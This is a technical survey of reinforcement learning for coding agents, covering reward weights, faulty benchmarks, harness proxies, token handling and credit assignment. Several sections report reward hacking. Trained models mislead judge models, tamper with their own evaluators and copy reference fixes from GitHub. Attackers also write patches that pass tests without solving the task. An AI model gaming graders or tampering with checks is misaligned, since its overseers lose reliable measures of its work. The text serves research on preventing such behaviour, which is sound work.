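These weights offer less protection in training than they seem to. Suppose a trainer uses such a score as the reward under GRPO, and all eight attempts at a task fail the code checks. One attempt gets the full 0.3 from the judge and the others get nothing. Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, that attempt receives an advantage of +2.65, the same as a single successful attempt would receive under pass-or-fail scoring. On tasks that the model can't yet solve, what it learns therefore depends only on the judge's scores.

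### Scoring the process

Final-state checks ignore how the agent reached that state. The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* argues that this loses information about both passing and failed attempts, because some that pass rely on hard-coded answers and some that fail contain good investigation. When choosing trajectories for fine-tuning, the model's developers therefore score nine aspects of the process: exploration, finding the right code, reasoning before editing, fidelity to the specification, respect for the project's conventions, small changes, quality of testing, recovery from errors, and honesty.

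Their reward for reinforcement learning has three tiers, with the most weight on the first:

| Tier | What affects the reward |
|---|---|
| Core task score | Full marks only if every fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass test passes |
| Penalties, whatever the outcome | Repeated or garbled text, faulty or misplaced tool calls, repeated calls within a turn, too many parallel calls, leftover debugging files |
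| Credit for failed attempts | Finding the relevant files, passing some of the tests |

The credit for finding files uses an F₂ score, which combines precision (the share of opened files that were relevant) with recall (the share of relevant files that the agent opened), and gives recall more weight:

$$F_2 = \frac{5 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{4 \times \text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

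If two files matter and the agent opens ten, including both, it scores 0.56. It gets the same score if it opens only one of the two and nothing else. Missing one relevant file therefore lowers the score as much as opening eight irrelevant ones, which makes sense because an agent can't fix code it hasn't found.

Credit for partial success needs care, because untouched code already passes the pass-to-pass tests.

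Some faults depend on context, and for these the developers use a judge with a rubric drawn from real failed attempts. It looks for problems such as editing code without first reproducing the bug, or finishing without running the relevant tests. The base model didn't apply the rubric strictly, so the developers trained it with reinforcement learning too, on attempts that people had annotated. If $G$ is the set of faults that people found and $P$ the set that the judge reported, the judge's reward is

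$$r = \frac{|G \cap P|}{|G|} - \lambda\,|P \setminus G|$$

A judge that finds three of four faults and reports one that isn't there gets 0.75 − λ. Without the penalty λ for false alarms, it could get full marks by reporting every fault on the list. (When people found no faults, the first term is 1.)

Several penalties also encourage efficiency, especially those for repeated calls and excessive parallel calls. The developers credit the reward system as a whole with reducing token use. A general penalty on tool calls would be riskier because running tests is also a tool call, so an agent could reduce the penalty by not checking its work. The later discussion of training across several harnesses covers the measured effects of rewarding fewer calls.

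Process scores can also reward style. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which researchers used GRPO to train a model against another model that scored its reasoning steps. When the researchers rephrased the trained model's answers, 43% of the gain in reward disappeared. Apparently, much of what the model had learned was to write in a way that the other model scored highly.

### Correct work rejected

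The best-known audit of rejected work concerns SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 coding tasks that software engineers had already screened for faults in 2024. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) announced that the company had stopped reporting scores on it. OpenAI had examined the 138 tasks that its o3 model failed to solve consistently over 64 runs, with at least six engineers reviewing each one. It found serious faults in 59.4% of them:

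- In 35.5%, the tests demand details of implementation that a correct solution needn't have. One task's tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appears nowhere in the description. A solution that calls the function something else fails before any test can run.
- In 18.8%, the tests cover features that the description doesn't mention. One task comes from a pull request that fixed three problems, but the description explains only one.
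- The other 5.1% have various faults.

OpenAI chose these tasks because a strong model struggled with them, so the rate for the whole benchmark is lower. The 59.4% amounts to about 82 tasks, or at least 16% of the 500.

OpenAI's second reason was contamination, meaning that models had seen the tasks during training. Every leading model it tested could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. Contamination can let a model pass an unfair test, because the model remembers the answer. In one task, the tests require a parameter called `edit_only` that the description doesn't specify. In its reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled the parameter from the software's release notes and decided to include it.

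The company at first recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, on which leading models went from solving 23.3% of tasks to 80.3% in eight months. It withdrew the recommendation after auditing that benchmark too. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated pipeline found 27.4% of the benchmark's 731 tasks broken, and human reviewers found 34.1% broken. In 9.4% of tasks, the reviewers named the opposite fault as the main problem, tests that let incomplete work pass.

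These are benchmarks, but builders make training tasks from pull requests in much the same way, so those tasks probably have similar faults. In training, if one attempt in a group happens to guess the name an unfair test expects, a correct attempt that fails the test gets the same negative advantage as a bad one, and the model learns to prefer the guess over equally good work. If no attempt guesses the name, the model learns nothing from the group.

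False rejections usually do modest harm. Gupta and Joshi cite a mathematics experiment in which correcting them raised the trained model's final score from 51.82 to 54.46.

A faulty sandbox can also produce wrong scores, even when the tests are good. In early rollouts for KAT-Coder, about 16% of trajectories contained at least one sandbox failure. Wrong environment variables alone flipped the reward on 6–7% of samples. The developers first blamed the learning algorithm for training collapses and spent considerable effort tuning it. After they repaired the sandbox and brought its errors below 2%, training collapsed about a tenth as often.

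### Wrong work accepted

*Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) examines how often tests accept wrong solutions. Rajan asked language models to write patches for 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified that would pass the tests without solving the problem. A passing patch counted only if it also behaved differently from the reference fix on the same inputs. This check was needed because some of the supposed cheats turned out to be the correct fix. Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded on 22.4% of the tasks and the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 on 57.8%.

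Not all of these differences are important. Only 21.8% of tasks had Sonnet 5.5 patches that gave a different result on a case the issue explicitly mentions. The attacker was also trying to cheat and had seen the tests and part of the reference fix.

A determined attacker can fool the tests on many tasks, but ordinary attempts go wrong less often. Rajan examined 873 trajectories from a set used to fine-tune an open coding agent, all of which had passed their tests with a patch that differed from the reference. In 19.4%, the patch gave a different result on a case described in the issue, though many of these differences were harmless, such as a change in ordering. A model reviewer judged 6.9% of the 873 to be wrong fixes, with a possible range of 6.4% to 10.5% based on a second reviewer's verdicts. The first reviewer judged 5.4% of the trajectories from R2E-Gym to be wrong.

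Agents can also pass by finding the answer instead of working it out. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), a repaired version of the benchmark, identified 351 solved tasks on which a leading model had copied the reference solution from GitHub. With GitHub blocked, the model still solved 237 of them. The new version disables network access while the agent works, removes the project's history, and undoes any changes to the tests before scoring. The old version only told agents not to edit the tests.

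Repairs of this kind take a lot of work. Rajan reports that the V2 team spent 404 engineer-hours repairing or retiring 480 tasks, or about 50 minutes each. Even so, attackers found a way past the tests in 23 of 100 tasks that Rajan sampled from the repaired benchmark. Language models can write extra tests much faster, but 61.9% of the tests they wrote in Rajan's trial failed on the reference fix. Adding those tests unchecked would have reduced false passes but caused correct fixes to be rejected.

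### How accepted mistakes can dominate a group

Suppose the tests for a hard task have a gap, so that one kind of wrong solution always passes. The model solves the task honestly in 5% of its attempts and produces this wrong solution in 10%. Under GRPO, some possible groups of eight look like this:

| Honest successes | Wrongly accepted | Advantage of each accepted attempt | Share of positive advantage going to wrong work |
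|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | +2.65 | 0% |
| 1 | 2 | +1.29 | 67% |
| 0 | 1 | +2.65 | 100% |
| 5 | 1 | +0.58 | 17% |

In the second row, a correct verifier would have given the honest success an advantage of +2.65 and each wrong solution −0.38. With the gap, the honest success and the two wrong solutions all get +1.29, which is about half of what the honest success should have received.

The third row is worse, and it is the most common case for this task. About 39% of groups contain the wrong solution and no honest success, because 0.95⁸ − 0.85⁸ ≈ 0.39. A correct verifier would fail every attempt in these groups and the model would learn nothing from them, but with the faulty verifier it learns only the mistake. About 16% of groups contain only honest successes, 18% contain both, and 27% contain neither.

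As the wrong solution becomes more common, it appears in more groups and the imbalance grows. If it fills whole groups, the task reward no longer changes the model. The same gap does less damage on an easier task, as in the last row, where five honest successes outweigh the single mistake.

### Random errors and errors a model can learn

The example depends on the wrong solutions having something in common. If the verifier instead accepted a random 10% of wrong attempts, most accepted attempts would still be wrong, but they would have little in common for the model to learn. An honest solution would pass every time, while any particular mistake would pass only one time in ten, so over many groups training would still favor honest solutions.

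*Rate or Fate?* (2026) summarizes such errors in one number:

$$J = \text{TPR} - \text{FPR}$$

TPR is the share of correct attempts that the verifier accepts, and FPR is the share of wrong attempts it accepts. A verifier that accepts 70% of correct work and 10% of wrong work has a $J$ of 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6. When $J$ is above zero, random errors mostly slow learning down. When it is zero or below, more training doesn't help and may do harm. Gupta and Joshi report that false acceptances did somewhat more harm than false rejections in the code experiments. Models scored 20.8 with a perfect verifier. With $J$ at 0.3, they scored 16.0 when most errors were false rejections and 14.6 when most were false acceptances.

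Some models can learn despite a surprising amount of random error in their rewards. In another experiment in the review, researchers reversed the rewards for 40% of the questions, and Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.82% to 72.02% on a mathematics benchmark, compared with 75.85% when all the rewards were correct. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when they reversed 30%.

Errors that a model can trigger are much more dangerous. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) studied verifiers that wrongly accept answers with a certain feature, such as a particular word. The damage depended mainly on how often the model produced that feature at the start and how well the feature went together with correct answers. In the worst case Gupta and Joshi report, pass@1 fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a correct verifier. When a trigger worked only half the time, the model didn't learn to use it. An average error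 rate measured before training can't distinguish these cases, because the model changes its behavior during training to suit the verifier.

Real test suites can be less harmful than this suggests. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained small models on 250 short programming tasks. One group of runs was rewarded using the original tests, about three per task, and the other using about a hundred generated tests per task. The weaker original tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points, but on new tasks the models trained on the stronger tests were only 0.20 points ahead, and the uncertainty range included zero. Nearly half of the programs that passed only the weak tests were wrong, so the gap wasn't small because those programs were actually correct.

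Zhang's explanation fits the distinction between random and learnable errors. Wrong programs passed at about the same rate from the first steps onward, and in the largest category all 55 were different. The models seem to have collected rewards for mistakes they already made, without discovering a general trick. But they had only 1 to 1.5 billion parameters and trained for 400 training steps on answers of at most 640 tokens. An agent that can explore its surroundings over hundreds of steps has far more opportunity to find such a trick.

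### What models learn from rewards they can game

Reward hacking means obtaining a high reward without doing what the task intended. Chan, Kalmath and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Enterprise Agent Performance with Reinforcement Learning via Verifiable Feedback Loops*, caught a clear case while training a small Qwen model to answer questions about contracts. A judge model compared each answer with a lawyer's reference. The trained model learned to write answers that misled the judge, and the developers noticed and wrote a stricter judge prompt. They then scored the same models again:

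| Model | Original judge | Hardened judge |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 4B after 100 steps | 71% | 56% |
| Qwen 4B after 300 steps | 90% | 32% |
| GPT-4.1 | 65% | 64% |
| GPT-5 | 76% | 73% |

The two GPT models, which hadn't trained against this judge, scored almost the same under both prompts, so the new judge wasn't simply harsher. Between steps 100 and 300, the Qwen model's training reward rose steadily and its apparent accuracy rose by 19 points, but its real accuracy fell by 24.

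Gupta and Joshi collect similar results. In one set of ten training runs on mathematics with a judge that answered only yes or no, five collapsed into worthless answers that the judge accepted, mostly within about 170 steps. On logic puzzles with a checker that tested only the final labels, one trained model listed individual cases instead of finding the rule in up to 74% of hard tasks. In an environment where the model could tamper with its own evaluator, Phi-4-mini ended up doing so in 99.9% of attempts and solved 1.2% of the tasks. Its early attempts at tampering failed and became rarer before they returned, so a decline early in training doesn't guarantee that tampering has stopped for good.

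Leading models also exploit graders. The review reports exploit rates between 0% and 22.3% across 13 leading models on tool-use tasks graded by scripts. These rates don't establish whether reinforcement learning caused the behavior.

### Spread to other misbehavior, and countermeasures

A model that learns to cheat on tests may also misbehave elsewhere. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic described a model that had learned reward hacking in production coding environments and then misbehaved in broader ways. They had given it hints about the cheats to make sure it discovered them. Further safety training on chat-like prompts made the model behave well in chat-like tests, but it still misbehaved in agentic ones. Rajan and Zhang both cite the study as a reason to take faulty rewards seriously. Zhang adds that the honest-looking mistakes in weak test suites may not have the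 same effect, since the model isn't knowingly cheating.

The most direct countermeasure is a verifier that is harder to fool. Rajan cites a project that set one agent to attack a benchmark's verifiers and another to repair them. This cut the success rate of Claude Opus 5's attacks on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, from 69.9% to 12.1%. New tests also need checking, so Rajan keeps one only if it passes on the reference fix and fails on the wrong fix. For 324 wrong fixes in one training set, this produced 290 working tests.

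Because some gaps will remain, researchers have also tried to limit what a model learns from cheating. One idea is that if a model associates cheating only with bad systems, learning to cheat might make it act like a bad system elsewhere. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) tested whether training could change this association in advance. The researchers fine-tuned a model on about 56,000 synthetic documents that described reward hacking as compatible with good behavior. They then trained it on 103 programming problems with deliberately incorrect tests, which rewarded cheating. The documents didn't prevent the model from misbehaving elsewhere.

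Inoculation prompting instead changes the training prompt to openly invite cheating, so that the model learns to cheat when asked and not as a general habit. The developers remove the invitation when training ends. MacDiarmid and colleagues found that this reduced the spread to other misbehavior. *Countdown-Code* (2026) tested the method with two small Qwen models on arithmetic puzzles that had a deliberate loophole. Both models used the loophole in nearly every training attempt, but almost never did once the invitation was removed. However, a model that cheats in nearly every training attempt gets very little practice at solving the puzzles, so the method doesn't make a bad reward useful.

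## How attempts made through a real harness are turned into training data

To update a model, GRPO and PPO require the text that came before each token the model wrote and the probability of that token. In a simple training loop, the trainer has this information because it assembles the prompt, runs the tools and adds the results itself. Claude Code, Codex and OpenClaw run their own loops, so the trainer receives only the separate calls to the model.

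The model calls in one attempt often don't form a single conversation. A harness may repeat a failed call, reformat the model's earlier messages before sending them back, or condense a long history. It may also start a subagent, which is another run of the model with its own prompt and history that does part of the job and returns a short result. Even a simple harness can split an attempt into several training sequences. In *Agent Lightning v1.0*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a coding agent through mini-SWE-agent, a deliberately minimal harness. Only 36% of attempts produced a single sequence, and the average was 2.4.

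### Capturing the calls

Song and colleagues' black-box method for ClawGym II runs each rollout in its own sandbox, which contains the task's files, the harness, and servers for extra tools such as web search. Many attempts at one task can run at once without changing each other's files, and the system deletes each sandbox when its rollout ends.

A harness normally sends its requests to a model company's server. Song and colleagues instead send them to a proxy, a program that passes each request to the model in training and returns the reply. For every call, the proxy records the exact input tokens, the tokens the model generated, information about the task, and each generated token's log-probability, which is the logarithm of the probability the model gave that token when choosing it.

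Harnesses expect replies in different formats, depending on whose models they were built for. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Polar*, describe how their proxy deals with this:

1. It works out from the request's address and headers whether the harness uses Anthropic's, OpenAI's or Google's format.
2. It converts the request to one common format and adds an instruction to return log-probabilities.
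3. It forwards the request to the model and stores the messages, tokens and log-probabilities.
4. It converts the reply back to the format the harness expects.

This translation lets a Qwen model run inside Claude Code, which is built to send requests to Anthropic's servers. The proxy works without information about how the harness plans or chooses tools.

Harnesses usually look for tool calls while a reply is still arriving, which occasionally cuts off a valid call. The ClawGym II proxy therefore holds each reply until it is complete and sends signals to keep the connection open in the meantime. A harness may also still be retrying something in the background when a rollout seems to be over, so the system waits until the number of recorded calls stops changing.

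### From scattered calls to a tree

At this point the trainer has a reward and a set of calls, most of which repeat earlier history. ClawGym II arranges the calls in a prefix tree with the task prompt as the root. It attaches each call to the existing node whose history matches the longest prefix of the call's input. Any new text between the model's previous reply and its next one must have come from the harness, usually as tool output, and the trainer masks it.

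Suppose OpenClaw runs the `stats.py` task from the first section, with one retry and one compaction:

| Call | Input | Model's output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Task prompt | A request to read `stats.py` |
| 2 | Task prompt, call 1, file contents | An edit with a missing bracket in the tool call |
| 3 | Same as call 2 | A valid edit, which returns nothing for an empty list |
| 4 | Input of call 3, the edit, its result | A request to run the tests |
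| 5 | A separate request to summarize the history, including the failed test | A summary |
| 6 | Task prompt, summary | An edit that returns zero |
| 7 | Input of call 6, the edit, its result | A request to run the tests |
| 8 | Input of call 7, the request, the passing tests | A closing message |

The calls form this tree:

```
Task prompt
├── 1  read file
│   ├── 2  malformed edit        removed: dead leaf
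│   └── 3  valid edit
│       └── 4  run tests         end of trajectory A
├── 5  write summary             excluded: compaction call
└── 6  corrected edit
    └── 7  run tests
        └── 8  closing message   end of trajectory B
```

Calls 2 and 3 have the same input, so they branch from the same node. OpenClaw rejected call 2, and nothing continues from it. Between compactions, the system keeps only the branch with the longest valid continuation, which here runs through call 3. It also excludes call 5, because writing a summary is a different job from solving the task. Two trajectories remain, one with calls 1, 3 and 4 and the other with calls 6, 7 and 8. Both receive the reward for the finished repair.

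Without the first filter, call 2 would receive this reward too, and training would make malformed edits more likely. But the filter also removes the penalty for malformed edits in failed attempts. A developer who wants the reward to discourage malformed edits, as KAT-Coder's does, would have to count them before filtering them out.

Song and colleagues also discard a whole rollout if its tree has more than a set number of leaves, because so many branches usually mean the model was stuck in repeated or failed generation.

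Merging calls saves a lot of computing. Suppose the task prompt has 10,000 tokens, and the summary and each completed step add 1,000 more apiece. If the trainer processed the six useful calls separately, it would read 69,000 input tokens. The two merged trajectories contain 25,000, and a tree that stores the shared prompt once needs only 15,000. In a test on real rollouts, Xu and colleagues found that merging reduced 1,185 training updates to 218 and cut the time for three training steps from 189.5 minutes to 35.2.

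### Why the trainer can't tokenize the text again

A harness works with text, but models are trained on tokens. Converting a saved transcript back to tokens may not recover the ones the model produced, because the same text can be split into tokens in more than one way. He et al. give the example of a model that wrote "having" as `h` and `aving`. When their system tokenized the word again as part of a later prompt, it could become `hav` and `ing`.

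If the attempt succeeded, the update should make `h` and `aving` more likely. A trainer that uses the new tokens would instead reinforce `hav` and `ing`, which the model didn't choose. The recorded probabilities would also belong to the wrong tokens. Suppose `h` was an unusual choice with a probability of 0.001, and `hav` had a probability of 0.5. The ratio $\rho_t$ in the clipped objective would start at 0.5/0.001 = 500, when it should start at 1 because the model hasn't changed yet. In a failed attempt, clipping doesn't limit the penalty for a ratio this high, so this one token could dominate the update. Hugging Face's *Agentic RL* (2026) describes the typical symptoms as occasional unexplained spikes in the loss and, eventually, a crash because two lists of numbers have different lengths.

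The harness can also change the text. Some harnesses read a tool call into a data structure and write it out again with different spacing or argument order. The chat template, which turns a list of messages into a prompt, can change the text too. He et al. found that Qwen's template sometimes removes a marker from the model's earlier reasoning.

The solution is called token-in, token-out. ClawGym II keeps each reply both as text and as the tokens that the model originally generated. The harness receives the text and can reformat it freely, while the trainer uses the tokens. The system tokenizes only what the harness adds, such as the result of a command.

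Hugging Face sums up the method as never re-encoding decoded tokens. For this to work in a loop that the trainer controls, the chat template only has to leave everything before a tool result unchanged when the result is added. Hugging Face checked 19 model families, and 18 met this condition. The exception was Qwen3, whose template drops an empty reasoning block when a tool result follows. A one-line change fixes this.

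Compaction is harder to handle because it removes the original tokens from the next prompt. Hugging Face suggests treating everything up to the last rewrite as a fixed prompt and training only on what follows. In the example, this would keep calls 6 to 8 and lose the earlier work. After many compactions, only a few hundred trainable tokens might remain out of tens of thousands. ClawGym II keeps more by making each stretch between compactions a separate trajectory.

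### Which prompt did the model read?

Restoring the original tokens can itself introduce an error. Suppose the model generates "having" as `h` and `aving`, and the harness sends the word back as text. The next prompt may then contain `hav` and `ing`, and the model chooses its next action based on those tokens. If the trainer puts `h` and `aving` back into the history, it evaluates that action under a prompt the model never received. He and colleagues therefore join two calls only when the tokens already match exactly, and otherwise start a new training sequence. This keeps every prompt accurate but breaks rollouts into more pieces, which helps explain the 36% figure.

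Xu and colleagues restore the original tokens when they merge calls, although He and colleagues list Polar among the systems that don't. The objection also applies to ClawGym II wherever the model read the harness's version during the rollout.

In practice the error seems to be small. *LEGO-RL* (Du, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) restores the original tokens wherever it can match a message to its recorded version. For Claude Code, matching tool calls by their identifiers instead of their exact text resolved 207 of 222 apparent mismatches. In each of three harnesses, the median correlation between the probabilities recorded during rollouts and those the trainer calculated afterwards was at least 0.998, and the correlation never fell below 0.989 at any training step. These figures don't cover the hardest cases, because LEGO-RL leaves out histories it can't match reliably.

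### Rebuilding the harness inside the trainer

In the white-box alternative, developers write the agent loop as part of the training system. The trainer then has access to every prompt, tool result and change to the context, so it doesn't need to reconstruct the conversation. Developers can also change any part of the loop.

But copying a mature harness takes a lot of work, and an exact copy is impossible if the company publishes only the finished program. *OpenForgeRL* (Yu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) points out that open projects often build a simplified version instead, so the model trains in one harness and works in another. Even an open harness may need substantial changes. According to Du and colleagues, agents based on OpenHands, an open coding harness, can need new startup code, different tools and a custom way of ending the task before a training framework can run them.

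Song and colleagues compared the two approaches. Their white-box loop had five kinds of tools, for shell commands, search, fetching pages, running code and handling files. They trained one 30-billion-parameter Qwen model in this loop and another through OpenClaw, then tested each in both harnesses on ClawGym-Bench:

| Model | Score in the white-box loop | Score in OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen model | 41.69 | 45.11 |
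| Trained in the white-box loop | 59.90 | 50.33 |
| Trained through OpenClaw | 51.37 | 62.62 |

Each model did best in the harness it was trained in, but both also improved in the other one. Training in a simple loop can therefore teach skills that are useful in a product, though in this test the model trained that way scored 12 points lower than the one trained through the product itself.

The comparison isn't entirely even, because the OpenClaw model was first briefly fine-tuned on recorded attempts, while the white-box model started from the original Qwen model. That fine-tuning alone raised the OpenClaw model's score on OpenClaw to 52.64, above the white-box model's final score there. Reinforcement learning through OpenClaw then added 9.98 points, while white-box training added 5.22 points to the same score. Training through the real harness still gave the larger gain, but by less than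 the table suggests.

### The main open systems

Before these black-box experiments, *Agent Lightning* (August 2025) proposed running agents outside the training framework so that developers could work on either one independently. Several frameworks now use a proxy to keep the two separate. FineEnvs' *The ultimate guide to multi-harness RL*, hosted on Hugging Face, covers training open models inside harnesses such as Claude Code and Codex.

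Microsoft's Agent Lightning v1.0 is a rewrite of the original in about 3,500 lines of code. A gateway forwards and stores the model calls, a controller starts the agents, and a trainer collects the records and updates the model. The agents run on an ordinary computing cluster, so users don't have to pay for a commercial sandbox service. He and colleagues raised a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model's score on SWE-bench Verified from 41.8% to 56.4% with about 6,000 training tasks.

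Polar divides the work between a central server, which hands out tasks, and gateways, which run the harness, capture its calls and score the result. It can prepare new sandboxes and run tests while other agents are still working. Adding a harness requires only a small adapter that writes its settings and starts it. Xu and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model separately through four harnesses, using 293 tasks, and tested each version on SWE-bench Verified in the harness it had trained in:

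| Harness | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Codex | 3.8% | 26.4% |
| Claude Code | 29.8% | 34.6% |
| Qwen Code | 34.6% | 35.2% |
| Pi | 34.2% | 40.4% |

The original model already solved about a third of the tasks in Qwen Code and Pi, so a lack of programming skill alone can't explain its very low score in Codex. Xu and colleagues attribute the large gain in Codex to its unfamiliar tools and procedures. Capturing calls from the real harness let the model practice with those tools.

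OpenForgeRL covers a wider range of work, including agents that control browsers and desktop programs from screenshots. It also builds training data in the simplest way, by making every call a separate sample and giving each one the final reward.

The systems differ most in what they do with calls that don't fit into one conversation:

| System | How it assembles calls | What it discards | Harnesses used in training |
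|---|---|---|---|
| ClawGym II | Prefix tree with the original tokens | Retries, subagent and compaction calls, rollouts with too many branches or a sandbox failure | OpenClaw, Claude Code |
| Agent Lightning v1.0 | Joins calls whose tokens match exactly | All but the last of several calls with the same prompt | mini-SWE-agent, plus search and general-purpose agents |
| Polar | Joins calls that continue the same history, and keeps subagents and compacted histories as separate sequences | No subagent or compaction calls | Codex, Claude Code, Qwen Code, Pi |
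| OpenForgeRL | Keeps every call separate | Every call from a rollout that ended in an error | ZeroClaw, OpenClaw, Codex, a simple loop, two screen-control harnesses |
| LEGO-RL | Matches messages and restores the original tokens | Subagent calls, compacted histories, rollouts with infrastructure failures | OpenHands, Claude Code, OpenCode |

The papers also disagree about unfinished rollouts. Yu and colleagues discard them because a network failure could otherwise give a good start a bad reward. They limit time rather than turns, since Codex has no setting for a turn limit and harnesses define a turn differently. Polar keeps the calls it captured before a timeout. Du and colleagues exclude timeouts and failed setups but keep rollouts that reach the limit on turns or tokens, because reaching those limits reflects the model's own behavior. They excluded 7.1% of rollouts in Claude Code, 6.4%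 in OpenCode and 2.4% in OpenHands.

A timeout, however, may result from an overloaded server or from the model starting a command that never finishes. If the trainer discards all timeouts, the model won't learn to avoid such commands.

### Does discarding subagent calls leave delegation untrained?

ClawGym II and LEGO-RL train only on the main agent's calls, though real harnesses increasingly rely on subagents for long jobs. The main agent's decision to start a subagent and the instructions it gives are still trained, because they are part of the main trajectory and share its reward. But the model gets no direct training in carrying out those instructions or reporting the result. It also gets no direct training in writing the summaries used for compaction. In the `stats.py` example, the corrected edit depended on a summary that mentioned the failed test, but the call that wrote the summary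 received no credit.

Song and colleagues exclude these calls because the final reward is a poor measure of their quality. Suppose the main agent asks a subagent to find every file that uses `mean`. The subagent lists them all correctly, but the main agent then writes a faulty repair and the tests fail. If both shared the reward, training would discourage a good search. It would also reinforce a useless report if the main agent succeeded despite it. Song and colleagues leave training on subagent and compaction calls to future work.

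Du and colleagues found that in Claude Code, subagent requests could get mixed into the main agent's record when both used the same session. This affected 6.3% of cases before they gave subagents separate sessions, and none in a later check of 27 rollouts. Separate records would also make it possible to score a subagent's work separately.

Polar shows that a system can keep these calls, but the evidence on giving them the final reward is mixed. Xu and colleagues treated every call as a separate sample with the final reward and observed significant reward hacking, which they attributed to noisy credit assignment. Yu and colleagues also gave every call the final reward. On ClawEval, a set of everyday tasks, reinforcement learning raised the share their model solved in all three attempts from 21.7% to 31.7%. The results may differ because Yu and colleagues compared average rewards between whole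 rollouts, so a rollout with many calls didn't distort the comparison. Neither group trained the same model with and without its subagent calls, which would directly test whether including them improves delegation.

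## How the model is updated from long and slow attempts

A short repair to `stats.py` takes about five tool calls. Other attempts take a hundred or more, but the verifier still returns only one number at the end. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026), from the Chinese AI company MiniMax, describes agent trajectories of up to 192,000 tokens with thousands of actions. It is harder to tell which actions helped in attempts this long. The attempts also take very different amounts of time, which creates a scheduling problem.

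### One score for a hundred tool calls

Credit assignment means working out which actions contributed to a result. GRPO gives every token in an attempt the same advantage and relies on averaging over many attempts. A pointless directory listing appears about as often in failures as in successes, so its positive and negative advantages roughly cancel. A helpful action appears more often in successes, so its average advantage stays positive.

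This averaging takes more attempts when each action has a smaller effect on success. Suppose the model solves a task 25% of the time, so its reward of 0 or 1 has a standard deviation of 0.433. If running the tests before finishing raises the success rate by ten percentage points, the random error in the average reward shrinks to the size of that effect after about 19 attempts, since (0.433/0.1)² ≈ 19. For an action that raises the success rate by one point, this takes about 1,900 attempts. A long attempt probably contains many actions with effects this small.

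MiniMax adds rewards during the attempt. Its models lose reward for malformed tool calls and for mixing languages, and gain some for finishing quickly. The advantage at step $t$ then counts only the rewards from that step onward:

$$A_t = \sum_{p=t}^{T} r_p - B$$

Here $r_p$ is the reward at step $p$, $T$ is the last step and $B$ is a baseline for the trajectory. A penalty for a malformed call at step 20 lowers the advantage of steps 1 to 20, but not that of step 21, which couldn't have caused it. The final test result still counts equally at every step, so this formula doesn't help identify which edit fixed the bug.

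### Several trajectories, one reward

Compaction can split a rollout into several trajectories, as in the prefix tree for `stats.py`. Song and colleagues give each trajectory the rollout's reward. For GRPO, they calculate the mean and standard deviation of the rewards over rollouts rather than trajectories, and every trainable token in a rollout gets that rollout's advantage.

Counting trajectories instead would distort the comparison. Suppose two of eight rollouts succeed, and the harness compacted one of the successes four times, splitting it into five trajectories. There would then be 12 rewards, six of them equal to 1. The advantage of a success would fall from +1.73 to +1.00 and that of a failure from −0.58 to −1.00, even though the share of rollouts that succeed is the same.

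Two trajectories can also start with the same model output, for example if the harness keeps the first few replies and condenses only the later ones. Song and colleagues count these shared tokens once per rollout. Otherwise, a rollout with five branches would give its opening actions five times the weight.

PPO needs a different adaptation because its advantage comes from the value model's predictions. The usual method adds up the changes in predicted value from step to step:

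$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t), \qquad A_t = \sum_{l \ge 0} (\gamma\lambda)^l\, \delta_{t+l}$$

The settings $\gamma$ and $\lambda$ reduce the influence of later steps. Song and colleagues set both to 1 and place the reward $R$ at the end of each trajectory. The intermediate predictions then cancel, which leaves the simple formula from the first section:

$$A_t = \big(V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)\big) + \big(V(s_{t+2}) - V(s_{t+1})\big) + \dots + \big(R - V(s_T)\big) = R - V(s_t)$$

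If the value model predicts 0.4 before an edit and the repair eventually succeeds, the edit's advantage is +0.6, whether success comes ten tokens later or fifty thousand. Early work therefore doesn't lose credit for being far from the result. But the value model has to predict a distant outcome accurately, and the advantages may be noisier without discounting. In practice, PPO and GRPO both stayed stable for 200 to 400 updates and reached broadly similar scores.

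### A value model with hindsight

The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* gives several reasons for preferring PPO with real harnesses. Compaction, subagents and rewritten queries can split one session into samples with different histories, which makes it hard to define a fair comparison group. Song and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing whole rollouts, but their version of GRPO still gives every token in a rollout the same advantage. With PPO, KAT-Coder's developers can penalize a faulty tool call or a harmful edit without penalizing the whole trajectory.

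The developers use an asymmetric actor-critic, in which the actor is the policy and the critic is the value model. The actor receives only what the harness would normally show it. During training, the critic can also receive the final result, test outcomes, code coverage, differences between patches, trajectory statistics and even later turns. The developers discard the critic after training, so the finished model doesn't need this information.

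Giving the value model access to later turns can remove some of the luck from scoring. Suppose the language model makes a correct edit, but the attempt later fails and earns a reward of 0 because of a missing package that it couldn't have foreseen. An ordinary value model might predict a reward of 0.7 before the edit, which would give the edit an advantage of −0.7. A value model with access to the later turns might predict 0.1, so the advantage would be only −0.1.

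However, the same information can hide mistakes. If the critic copied the final result into every prediction, every advantage in the simple formula above would be zero, even for the edit that broke the program. Hindsight therefore helps only if the critic's predictions don't follow the result too closely.

### Two engines, two probabilities

Training systems usually run the model in two programs. An inference engine such as vLLM generates the rollouts, and a training engine such as FSDP or Megatron calculates the updates. Both load the same weights, but they can assign different probabilities to the same token.

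Much of the difference comes from rounding, because the engines add numbers in different orders and use different code for the same operations. If a computer keeps three significant digits, adding 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 from left to right gives 100, but adding the two small numbers first gives 101. The problem is worse in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a few of many subnetworks. A tiny rounding difference can switch a token to another subnetwork and change all later calculations.

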